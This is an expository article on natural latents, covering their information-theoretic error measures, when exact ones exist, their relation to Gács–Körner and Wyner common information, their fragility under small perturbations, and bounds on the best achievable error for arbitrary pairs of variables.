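# When natural latents exist and how their approximation errors grow

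## What is a natural latent, and how are its errors measured?

A natural latent is a random variable that captures everything two or more observed variables have in common, and nothing else. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. If two chunks of gas at equilibrium are some distance apart, a thermometer in either one gives the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help predict the motion in the other. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea in a series of online posts and collected its main results in *Natural Latents* (2025). They wanted to know when two agents who model the same world with different internal variables are guaranteed to be able to translate between those variables. The mathematics is ordinary probability and information theory, and most of it concerns only three random variables.

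Hardly any real system meets the conditions exactly. Two thermometers disagree in the last decimal place, and neighbouring chunks of gas remain slightly correlated even once the temperature is known. The theory therefore uses information theory to measure how far a variable falls short of being a natural latent.

### Information in bits

The entropy of a variable X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

is the average number of bits it takes to specify the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result in advance. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who has seen X, and it equals H(X,Y) − H(X). The suit of a playing card has 2 bits of entropy, for instance, and 1 bit remains for someone who has seen whether the card is red or black.

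The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives an example in which X and Y each take ten equally likely values, and both always fall in the lower five or both in the upper five. The entropy of Y is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Learning X leaves five equally likely values for Y, which reduces the entropy to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

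Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is how much X and Y reveal about each other to someone who already knows Z. If X and Y are both copies of a fair coin toss Z, then I(X;Y) is 1 bit and I(X;Y|Z) is zero. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. If X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z records only whether they match, then I(X;Y) is zero, but anyone who knows Z can work out either toss from the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

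Last comes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ ( p(x) / q(x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. If a coin is fair (P) and the model (Q) gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is 0.21 bits. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen under P. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the divergence of the true joint distribution P(X,Y) from the product P(X)P(Y), under which X and Y are independent.

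The following example illustrates all the definitions. Let S, A and B be independent fair coins, and let the observed variables be X = (S, A) and Y = (S, B). X and Y share the bit S, and each also has a private bit. X and Y each have 2 bits of entropy, their mutual information is 1 bit, and seeing one leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the other.

### What makes a latent natural

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) defines a latent Λ over observables X and Y by any conditional distribution P(Λ|X,Y), with the joint distribution of X and Y held fixed. In other words, a latent is any rule, random or deterministic, for producing one more variable from the observables. This is broader than the usual sense in statistics, where "latent variable" suggests a hidden cause, such as an intelligence factor behind test scores. A latent here need not cause anything. In the three-coin example,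 the shared bit S, the private bit A and an unrelated fourth coin C are all latents.

A natural latent Λ must satisfy one mediation condition and two redundancy conditions, one for each of the observables X and Y. Mediation means that X and Y are independent given Λ, so once Λ is known, neither observable gives any further information about the other. Redundancy means that either observable alone gives as much information about Λ as both together. *A visual guide to natural latents* summarizes these conditions as "all and only", since a mediating latent contains all the information that X and Y share, and a redundant one contains only shared information.

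Each condition amounts to a factorization of the joint distribution. Mediation holds exactly when

P(X,Y,Λ) = P(Λ) P(X|Λ) P(Y|Λ),

and the redundancy conditions hold exactly when

P(X,Y,Λ) = P(X,Y) P(Λ|X) and

P(X,Y,Λ) = P(X,Y) P(Λ|Y).

The second formula describes generating the latent by drawing X and Y together, then drawing Λ using X alone. If this procedure reproduces the true joint distribution, Y gives no information about Λ beyond what X gives.

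The shared bit S passes all these tests. Given S, the only remaining uncertainty in X and Y comes from the two private coins, which are independent, and either observable determines S. The pair (S, A) also mediates, but it fails a redundancy condition because X reveals A and Y does not. The unrelated coin C satisfies both redundancy conditions trivially, since neither observable carries any information about it, but it fails to mediate because X and Y remain dependent given C.

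Wentworth and Lorell draw these factorizations as Bayes nets, diagrams in which each variable depends on the variables whose arrows point to it. Mediation is the diagram X ← Λ → Y, and the first redundancy condition is the chain Y → X → Λ. The arrows have no causal meaning here. Each diagram represents a factorization that a given joint distribution may or may not satisfy. A distribution can satisfy a diagram even if some of the arrows are unnecessary. For example, three fully independent variables satisfy all of these diagrams.

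### From factorizations to errors

The right-hand side of each factorization is itself a probability distribution over X, Y and Λ. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is therefore a natural measure of how badly the factorization fails, and this is the convention in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*: a distribution satisfies a diagram to within ε if that divergence is at most ε bits. For the three diagrams at issue, the divergence reduces to something simpler. Take the redundancy condition in which Λ depends on X alone, and write E for the average over the true distribution:

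D( P(X,Y,Λ) ‖ P(X,Y) P(Λ|X) ) = E log₂ ( P(Λ|X,Y) / P(Λ|X) )

= H(Λ|X) − H(Λ|X,Y)

= I(Λ;Y|X).

The first line factors P(X,Y,Λ) as P(X,Y) P(Λ|X,Y), so P(X,Y) cancels. The second splits the logarithm to give two conditional entropies, and the third applies the definition of conditional mutual information. The error is therefore the information Y gives about the latent beyond what X already gives. Exchanging X and Y gives the other redundancy error, I(Λ;X|Y).

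Mediation works the same way, with P(Λ) as the factor that cancels:

D( P(X,Y,Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X|Λ) P(Y|Λ) ) = E log₂ ( P(X,Y|Λ) / ( P(X|Λ) P(Y|Λ) ) )

= H(X|Λ) + H(Y|Λ) − H(X,Y|Λ)

= I(X;Y|Λ).

Some authors state the conditions as KL divergences, while others, including Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, start from conditional mutual informations. The two conventions give identical numbers. With more than two observables, the mediation error is still a KL divergence, and *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* identifies it as the total correlation of the observables given the latent.

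Each of the three errors, I(X;Y|Λ), I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X), measures the dependence between two of the variables given the third. The conditions are therefore symmetric, though the words "mediation" and "redundancy" make this hard to see. If Λ meets the conditions for X and Y, then X meets them for Y and Λ. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell suggest using this symmetry to find such latents in a dataset, by searching for triples of measured variables in which each one mediates between the other two.

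A latent with a small mediation error and small redundancy errors of this kind is a stochastic natural latent. Some results bound each error by ε, while others bound the total error, the sum of all three. The choice changes a constant by at most a factor of three, which matters when comparing constants.

### Noise, and the deterministic version

Appending the unrelated coin C to the shared bit S makes the latent the pair (S, C) but doesn't change the stochastic errors. The pair still mediates between the observables, and since neither observable carries any information about C, neither adds information about the pair beyond what the other gives. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) makes the general point that a stochastic natural latent can contain any amount of such noise.

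The deterministic definition excludes it. This definition keeps the mediation error but replaces the redundancy errors with H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable. A latent is a deterministic natural latent if all three errors are small. The two entropies can also be written as diagram errors. Wentworth and Lorell write Λ ← X → Λ, with the latent appearing twice, to express that X determines Λ. The error of that diagram is I(Λ;Λ|X), the information Λ carries about its own copy given X, which equals H(Λ|X).

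If the conditional entropy H(Λ|X) is ε bits, the best guess of Λ from X is correct with probability at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.1, this lower bound is about 93 percent.

Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger. By definition

I(Λ;X|Y) = H(Λ|Y) − H(Λ|X,Y) ≤ H(Λ|Y),

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The equation also gives the exact size of the gap. Each deterministic redundancy error exceeds its stochastic counterpart by H(Λ|X,Y), the randomness that is left in the latent when both observables are in view. The total errors therefore differ by exactly 2H(Λ|X,Y), and a latent that is a function of the observables has the same errors under both definitions.

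The table gives the errors, in bits, for several latents in the three-coin example. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the error for someone who sees X and the second for someone who sees Y.

| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors | Total, stochastic | Total, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit S | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
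| S and the unrelated coin C | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| S and the private bit A | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C alone | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Whether A and B match | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |

The last row shows the matching-coins effect again. X and Y share only 1 bit, but someone who knows whether the private bits match can work out all of Y from X, so conditioning on this latent raises their dependence to 2 bits.

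The noise in (S, C) is easy to remove by discarding the coin, but noise is not always so easy to separate. In the main example of *$500 Bounty Problem*, X and Y are two batches of 500 rolls of the same die, and the latent is the die's unknown bias. Given the bias, the rolls are independent, so mediation is exact, and either batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias as both together. But 500 rolls leave the later decimal places of the bias uncertain, and the more of them the latent includes, the larger its conditional entropy. Dropping those digits lowers the entropy but leaves some dependence between the batches, because the digits carry a little information about the rolls. Whether some compromise always works was an open question until August 2026, when Lorell, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published a machine-checked proof that some deterministic latent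 always comes within a constant factor of the best stochastic one.

Randomness in a latent can be useful. *A visual guide to natural latents* describes a latent that labels some ambiguous outcomes according to X alone, and so contains information that Y lacks. Labeling those outcomes by a coin toss instead removes that redundancy error but introduces a mediation error. The broader, stochastic definition is therefore worth having, even though the deterministic one is easier to work with.

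### Why two agents would want one

Wentworth and Lorell's motivating problem has two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned the same probability distribution over X and Y, so no observation of these variables could favour one agent's model over the other's. Their models may still use entirely different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B. Each latent mediates between X and Y, meaning that it fully explains their dependence. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. The same problem arises between humans and AI systems, or between a scientific theory and its eventual replacement.

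Alice has this guarantee exactly when her latent is a deterministic natural latent. One direction is easy to show. Bob can use X itself as his latent, since X trivially mediates between X and Y, and he can also use Y. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might pick, it must be a function of X and also a function of Y, which are the redundancy conditions.

For the other direction, the inequality to prove is

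H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ_B) + H(Λ_A|X) + H(Λ_A|Y).

Wentworth and Lorell prove their version with diagrams, but a proof using the kind of algebra in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* is shorter. H(Λ_A|Λ_B) is the sum of the part that X accounts for, I(Λ_A;X|Λ_B), and the part that remains once X is known, which is at most H(Λ_A|X). The first part is at most the information that X carries about Y and Λ_A together, given Λ_B. By the chain rule, that information equals I(X;Y|Λ_B) plus a remainder of at most H(Λ_A|Y). Adding these bounds gives the inequality. If Bob's latent mediates well and Alice's can be recovered from either observable, all the terms on the right are small, and Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's.

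Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines this median exactly. The second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. Given the bias, the batches are independent. The inequality then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median. Wentworth and Lorell state a bound of about 0.12 bits because they count the larger redundancy error twice, and they leave the sharper bound as an exercise.

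When both agents use deterministic natural latents, the argument applies in both directions, so each latent nearly determines the other. In the three-coin example, Alice might use S and Bob might use the same bit with 0 and 1 exchanged, in which case their latents differ only in how the values are labeled.

The guarantee is weaker for stochastic latents. Suppose Alice uses (S, C) and Bob uses S. Bob has everything that Alice's latent reveals about X and Y, but he cannot recover her coin. In general, as long as the noise in the two latents is independent given the observables, Alice's latent adds little about X and Y for someone who has Bob's. In a note on the online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say that an earlier draft relied on stochastic latents and so had an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything.

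All of this assumes that Alice can find a natural latent, and many pairs of variables have none with small errors. The first questions are therefore which joint distributions allow errors of exactly zero, whether a slight change to such a distribution destroys the latent, and how low the total error can go for an arbitrary pair. Another is how errors grow when one changes the latent, either by drawing it afresh from a single observable or by replacing a stochastic latent with a deterministic one. With more than two observables, there are also two possible definitions, since one can require that the latent be recoverable from any single observable, or only from the remaining observables when any one is left out.

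## When does an exact natural latent exist, and how fragile is it?

An exact natural latent exists only if the possible values of X and Y fall into one or more separate blocks, and X and Y are independent within each block. The block's label is then a natural latent, and every other exact natural latent is that label with noise added.

### Joining the values that can occur together

Suppose X and Y each take finitely many values. We can draw a graph with a dot for each value of X and each value of Y that has positive probability, and a line between x and y whenever P(x,y) > 0. Two dots are in the same connected component exactly when a path of lines joins them. The component label J identifies the component that contains the observed values of X and Y. A line joins any x and y that can occur together, so the observed values are always in the same component, and either value alone determines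 J.

Now take any exact redund Λ, meaning a latent whose two redundancy errors are both zero. Whenever P(x,y) > 0, the redundancy conditions require

P(Λ|x) = P(Λ|x,y) = P(Λ|y).

The two ends of any line therefore give the same distribution for Λ. Moving along a second line from either end leaves that distribution unchanged, and so does a third, so it is the same throughout the component. The observables can affect Λ only through the component label:

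P(Λ|X,Y) = P(Λ|J).

Wentworth and Lorell give this argument in a 2025 post, where they offered a bounty for an approximate version. The argument also shows that a maximal redund always exists in the exact case. J is a redund because either observable determines it, and no other exact redund carries information about the observables that J lacks. Whether a maximal redund exists is much harder to settle when the errors are small rather than zero.

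### Adding the mediation condition

J always satisfies the redundancy conditions, so it is a natural latent whenever it also mediates between X and Y. If J fails to mediate, no other latent can do better. To see why, suppose some exact natural latent Λ exists. Since J is a function of X, the chain rule splits the mediation error of Λ into two parts:

0 = I(X;Y|Λ) = I(J;Y|Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ,J).

Neither part can be negative, so both are zero. J is also a function of Y, which makes the first part equal to H(J|Λ), so Λ determines J. The second part being zero means that X and Y are independent given Λ and J together. But Λ carries no information about the observables beyond what J carries, so removing it from the condition changes nothing, and X and Y are independent given J alone. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if

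I(X;Y|J) = 0.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell state the condition slightly differently. X and Y must be independent given the value of a deterministic constraint, which is a pair of functions for which f₁(X) = f₂(Y) always holds. J is the only constraint that can work. Any other would have to merge two components, and X and Y cannot be independent within the merged component because a value of X from one of the original components never occurs with a value of Y from the other.

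The table below gives a joint distribution with two blocks.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Each block has probability 0.5, so J is a fair bit. In the upper block, y₁ is four times as likely as y₂, whether x₁ or x₂ occurs. In the lower block, y₃ is 1.5 times as likely as y₄ in both rows. Once the block is known, the row does not help predict the column, and J is an exact natural latent. The mutual information between X and Y is exactly the 1 bit that J carries.

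A block can fail in two ways. First, its rows may not be proportional. Changing the upper block to 0.25 and 0.05 in the first row, and 0.15 and 0.05 in the second, keeps all the row and column totals the same but makes y₁ five times as likely as y₂ in the first row and only three times as likely in the second. I(X;Y|J) rises to about 0.004 bits, and no exact natural latent exists. Second, a block may contain an empty cell. With 0.20 and 0.10 in the first row, and 0.20 and 0 in the second, the upper block is still connected, since x₁ occurs with both y₁ and y₂, and x₂ occurs with y₁. But seeing x₂ rules out y₂, and I(X;Y|J) is about 0.085 bits.

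The proof also describes every exact natural latent that the original table allows. Such a latent must determine J, and given J it must be independent of the observables. Suppose Λ is a random whole number from 1 to 8 in the upper block, and either 9 or 10, with equal chances, in the lower one. Λ determines the block, and given the block it is independent of X and Y, so all three stochastic errors are zero. But Λ isn't a function of the observables. Even given both X and Y, 3 bits of uncertainty about Λ remain in the upper block and 1 bit in the lower, or 2 bits on average, so each deterministic redundancy error is 2 bits. The amount of noise depends on the block, so the noise isn't independent of J, but replacing Λ with J still removes all of it without introducing any error. In the exact case, a stochastic natural latent always guarantees a deterministic one.

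Any noise in Λ must leave the block J recoverable. If Λ is J with its value flipped one time in ten, it still meets both redundancy conditions exactly, but it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about J. X and Y each determine J, so they remain dependent given Λ, and the mediation error is also 0.47 bits.

### Common information in 1973 and 1975

Information theorists had studied the component label for decades before anyone spoke of natural latents. Peter Gács and János Körner introduced it in 1973 in *Common information is far less than mutual information*. In their setup, two people watch a long series of independent draws of X and Y, one seeing only the Xs and the other only the Ys. Without communicating, each computes a string of bits from what they have seen, and the two strings must almost certainly agree. Gács and Körner showed that the longest such string has H(J) bits per draw. The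 two people can therefore do no better than record the component label for each draw, even though they may process the whole series at once and have a small chance of disagreeing.

The quantity H(J) is now known as the Gács–Körner common information, K(X;Y). Equivalently, as *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) defines it, it is the largest entropy of any variable that is a function of X alone and also a function of Y alone. Because J is a function of both observables,

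I(X;Y) = H(J) + I(X;Y|J).

So K(X;Y) is never more than the mutual information, and the two are equal exactly when an exact natural latent exists.

A classical theorem, the double Markov lemma, also covers variables that meet only the redundancy conditions. If I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y) are both zero, then there are functions g₁ and g₂ such that g₁(X) = g₂(Y) with probability one, and Λ is independent of (X, Y) given this common value. The proof groups the values of X by the distribution they give for Λ, and does the same for Y. Redundancy makes the two distributions equal whenever x and y occur together, so the two groupings always agree. The lemma is an exercise in Csiszár and Körner's information theory textbook, and Hayashi and Zhao (2026) prove it in *Double Markovity for quantum systems* before extending it to quantum states.

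This is nearly the connected-component argument, with two differences. First, the grouping depends on Λ and can be coarser than J. If Λ is an unrelated coin flip, all the values of X fall into a single group, however many components there are. Second, the lemma also applies to continuous variables, for which a graph of individual values is of little use because each value has probability zero. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian with a correlation strictly between 0 and 1, no non-constant function of X can always equal a function of Y, so an exact redund must be independent of both observables and cannot mediate between them. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) concludes that such pairs have no exact natural latent.

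Aaron Wyner approached common information from the side of mediation. In *The common information of two dependent random variables* (1975), Wyner considered every variable W that makes X and Y conditionally independent, and asked how little information about the pair such a variable can carry:

C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;W), over all W with I(X;Y|W) = 0.

Suppose a sender sees a series of paired draws of X and Y, and one receiver wants to reconstruct the Xs and another the Ys. The sender can broadcast a common message to both receivers and also send each a private one. C(X;Y) is the smallest number of bits per draw that the common message can have when the total length of all the messages is as short as possible.

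Wyner's common information is never less than the mutual information and is usually more. For a symmetric binary pair in which Y differs from X one time in ten, *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the best mediator as a fair bit W. X and Y are each a copy of W, independently flipped about 5.3 percent of the time, so exactly one of them is flipped one time in ten. W carries 0.873 bits about the pair, while the mutual information is 0.531 bits and the Gács–Körner common information is zero.

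The excess over the mutual information has a simple interpretation. If W mediates exactly, the chain rule gives

I(X,Y;W) − I(X;Y) = I(W;X|Y) + I(W;Y|X).

The right-hand side is W's total redundancy error. In the symmetric pair, W mediates perfectly but has 0.342 bits of redundancy error, 0.171 for each observable. The left-hand side can reach zero only if some exact mediator also has no redundancy error, and such a mediator is by definition an exact natural latent.

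Since

K(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C(X;Y),

the two common informations coincide only when both equal the mutual information, and this happens exactly when an exact natural latent exists. If either one equals the mutual information, so does the other. Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript from 1974 that went unprinted for decades, call this "somewhat surprising". They had entered a dispute about which definition was the right one. Wyner objected to the earlier definition because it depends only on which probabilities are zero. Ahlswede and Körner replied that nothing deserves the name "common information" if it can exceed the mutual information, and that the question has no single answer because it depends on who encodes and who decodes. An exact natural latent exists in just those cases where the dispute doesn't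 matter.

Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, list the equivalent conditions together. One is the existence of a variable Z that satisfies three conditional independences, which are the mediation condition and the two redundancy conditions. The paper studies a cryptographic problem in which two people want to generate X and Y so that one ends up with X, the other with Y, and neither learns more about the other's value than their own reveals. If an exact natural latent exists, one of them can draw J at random and announce it, and each can then privately draw a value from the corresponding block. The announcement reveals nothing more about either value, because each person could work out J from their own value anyway. If no exact natural latent exists, the pair can't do this over an ordinary communication line.

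Wang and colleagues also give a convenient test, which merges any values of X that give the same distribution for Y, does the same for Y, and checks whether each merged variable determines the other. In the table above, x₁ and x₂ merge because their rows are proportional, and so do x₃ and x₄. The columns merge in the same way, leaving two two-valued variables that always match. If we change the first row to 0.25 and 0.05 and the second to 0.15 and 0.05, those rows no longer merge. The test then fails because y₁ doesn't determine whether X is x₁ or x₂.

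When the test fails for a fixed pair with finitely many values, even more and more complicated latents cannot bring the total error arbitrarily close to zero. Csirmaz (2023) proves this in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* by studying the set of all triples I(X;Z|Y), I(Y;Z|X), I(X;Y|Z), where Z can be any variable. These are the three stochastic errors of a latent Z. Each triple in the set comes from some latent with at most |X||Y| + 3 values, where |X| and |Y| count the values of the observables, so the set contains all its limit points. If total errors could come arbitrarily close to zero, some latent would therefore reach zero exactly, which the failed test rules out.

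Csirmaz also gives an inequality that can prove a particular pair has no exact natural latent. For any two further variables U and V, every latent Z satisfies

total stochastic error of Z ≥ I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|U) − I(X;Y|V) − I(U;V).

So a single choice of U and V that makes the right-hand side positive limits every possible latent. Csirmaz finds such a choice whenever a block has an empty cell or rows that aren't proportional, by taking U and V to be copies of X and Y altered with a small probability.

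### How little it takes to destroy an exact latent

The exact theory depends on which probabilities are exactly zero. In the 4-by-4 table, no value from the upper block ever occurs with a value from the lower block. Moving a probability of one in a billion into the cell for x₁ and y₃ adds a line that joins the two components into one. J is then constant, and every exact redund is independent of the observables. X and Y are still strongly dependent, so no exact natural latent exists.

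The graph is also connected whenever every cell has positive probability, however small. An exact natural latent then exists only if X and Y are independent, in which case the constant latent is a natural latent. Almost any measurement noise gives every cell some probability. If the sixteen probabilities in a 4-by-4 table are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, none of them is zero and X and Y are not exactly independent, so no exact natural latent exists.

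The symmetric binary pair shows how abrupt the change is. The next table compares the three quantities, in bits, as the probability q that Y differs from X increases from zero. The first two columns of results follow the worked example in *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, which describes the noise as replacing Y with a new fair coin flip with probability 2q. The last column uses Wyner's mediator.

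| Flip probability q | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

At q = 0, the shared bit is an exact natural latent, and the mutual information, Wyner's common information and the Gács–Körner common information are all 1 bit. A flip once in 200 draws lowers the mutual information by less than 5 percent and Wyner's common information by half a percent, but it reduces the Gács–Körner common information to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, Wyner's common information changes continuously with the distribution and the Gács–Körner common information does not. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) makes the same point about larger graphs. A graph can have zero Gács–Körner common information even if removing a few lines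 with little total probability would split it into many components, each with substantial probability.

However, only the exact latent vanishes. At q = 0.005, the copy latent Λ = X mediates perfectly, X determines it, and Y leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. That uncertainty is its total error, and it falls to zero as q does. The exact theory puts this pair in the same class as one with hardly any dependence, so it can't distinguish a pair with an excellent approximate latent from a pair without one.

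### Two distributions 50 bits apart

Allowing approximate latents does not make the theory stable in every respect. The guarantee for two agents assumes that they have learned exactly the same distribution over the observables, but real agents will disagree a little. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, show that the obvious extension of the guarantee to such agents is false, because two agents can have close distributions and still have natural latents that carry substantially different information.

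In their counterexample, X and Y are each a million bits long. They begin with two very different distributions. Under P₀, X is uniformly random and Y is an exact copy of it, so the copy latent Λ = X is an exact natural latent. Under Q₀, X and Y are independent and uniformly random, so the constant latent is an exact natural latent. The post compares the pair to a communication channel that works perfectly under P₀ and has completely broken down under Q₀. Alice and Bob each believe mostly in one of these distributions and give the other a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰:

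P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀ (Alice),

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀ (Bob).

The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction. Under P, the two observables almost always match, and Bob considers any given matching pair about 2⁵⁰ times less likely than Alice does. Under Q, they almost never match, and Alice underestimates the probability of any given mismatched pair by about the same factor.

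Both agents still have natural latents with very small errors. For Bob, the constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information between X and Y under Q. The observables have a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of sharing a million bits, so this error is about 2⁻³⁰ bits, or roughly a billionth of a bit. For Alice, the copy latent mediates perfectly, and its only error, also about 2⁻³⁰ bits, comes from the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that Y carries no information about X. Yet Alice's latent carries a million bits of information about the observables, while Bob's carries none.

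More generally, if the observables are N bits long and the weight is 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N/2ᴹ bits, and the latents differ by N bits of information. If the errors must stay below a thousandth of a bit, N can be as large as 2ᴹ/1000, so the difference between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence. No bound on this difference can therefore be proportional to the divergence or to any fixed power of it.

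The fifty-bit divergence in the counterexample is small next to the two million bits of the observables, but it is large enough that a single look at X and Y would settle, almost beyond doubt, which agent was right, since P and Q make opposite predictions about whether X and Y match. The construction also can't be adapted to agents who nearly agree. The errors N/2ᴹ are small only if M is larger than log₂ N, so a large difference between the latents always requires a divergence of at least several bits. The original guarantee, for agents with identical distributions, still holds.

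A reader commenting on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that the behaviour was a defect, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can, and should be able to, overturn the way researchers divide up a whole system. The reader also suggested that sensible agents would keep the two hypotheses apart instead of looking for one latent to cover the mixture. Keeping them apart works well here. Let Λ equal X if X and Y match, and a blank symbol if they don't. Given Λ, the observables are either determined or almost independent, so the mediation error is negligible. Given either observable alone, the only uncertainty about Λ is whether X and Y match. Alice and Bob are both nearly certain of the answer, and each redundancy error is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits. For both of them, this latent's total error is thousands of times smaller than that of the latent they started with.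 They can therefore use the same latent. It still carries a million bits for Alice and almost none for Bob, but only because Bob expects to see the blank.

Wentworth and Lorell looked for a more general remedy. Alice draws a fresh X from her distribution for X given the observed Y, and a fresh Y from her distribution for Y given the observed X. Her latent is the pair of new values. Bob does the same with his own distributions. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the average divergence between P(X|Y) and Q(X|Y) is at most D(P ‖ Q), and so is the one between P(Y|X) and Q(Y|X). Given the observables, the two latents' distributions therefore diverge by at most 2D(P ‖ Q) on average, or about 100 bits in the example. With n observables the factor is n, which is why Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre. The bound also applies only to the latents' distributions given the observables, and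 the amounts of information the latents carry still differ by about a million bits.

Two other remedies in the post are to replace KL divergence with a different measure of closeness, and to judge both agents' latents by a single true distribution. Neither had solved the problem by September 2025, when *Natural Latents* appeared, still assuming exact agreement. In the online discussion of that paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that the theorems don't always hold when the agents agree only approximately. They added that the problem doesn't affect a version based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter computer programs.

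## How good a natural latent does an arbitrary pair of variables have?

Exact natural latents are rare and easily destroyed, so it is more useful to ask how small the total error can be for a given pair of variables. A few simple latents give an upper bound on this minimum error for every pair. Lower bounds are much harder to prove, and the exact minimum is known for only a few families of pairs.

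### Latents that every pair has

The constant latent never varies, so either observable determines it and both its redundancy errors are zero. It also explains nothing, so its mediation error is the whole of I(X;Y). The copy latent Λ = X has the opposite fault. It mediates perfectly, because nothing about X is left to learn once X is known, and X determines it. Its only error is H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the copy for someone who sees Y. Copying Y instead costs H(Y|X). As Alfred and Jeremy point out, these latents are available for any pair, so the best deterministic latent satisfies

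total error ≤ min { I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X) }.

The same limit applies to the best stochastic latent, because a latent that is a function of the observables has the same errors under both definitions.

I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) add up to H(X), so they can't both exceed half of it. The smallest achievable total error is therefore at most half of H(X) or H(Y), whichever is smaller. If X is the answer to a yes-or-no question, some latent has a total error of at most half a bit, however complicated Y is.

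Alfred and Jeremy also consider functions of both observables. Someone who knows one observable needs only the other to compute such a latent, so its redundancy errors are at most H(Y|X) and H(X|Y). Its mediation error is at most the smaller of H(X) and H(Y), not I(X;Y) as they claim. In the three-coin example, conditioning on the latent that records whether the private bits match raises the mutual information between X and Y from 1 bit to 2.

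In numerical searches over pairs of fair bits, Alfred and Jeremy found no deterministic latent that beat the constant and copy latents. When the bits were far from fair, other latents did somewhat better. These results suggested that the upper limit was a reasonable guide to the true minimum error, and Alfred and Jeremy hoped to prove that no stochastic latent could have an error below some fixed fraction of that limit.

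A reader's counterexample ruled that out. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared prefix is a natural latent with zero total error. But I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits, so the limit can be wrong by any amount.

It fails because the two strings have identical prefixes but independent remaining bits. The copy latent suits the prefixes and the constant latent suits the remaining bits, so either one is wrong for half of each string.

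The trivial latents can be improved. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012) show in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* that the component label is the best latent with no redundancy error. We can improve the copy of X by first merging values of X that give the same distribution for Y. The merged copy has the smallest error of any latent that mediates perfectly and adds nothing for someone who has seen X. In the string example, merging reduces X to the shared prefix, and the error falls to zero.

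These improvements also stop helping when there is a little noise. Suppose each pair of shared bits now differs one time in a hundred, and each pair of private bits matches 51 percent of the time. Every combination of strings is then possible, so the component label is constant. No two values of X give the same distribution for Y, so no values can be merged. The smallest of the three quantities is I(X;Y), at about 0.92k bits, but the first k bits of X have a total error of only about 0.08k bits.

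### A coin tossed in two batches

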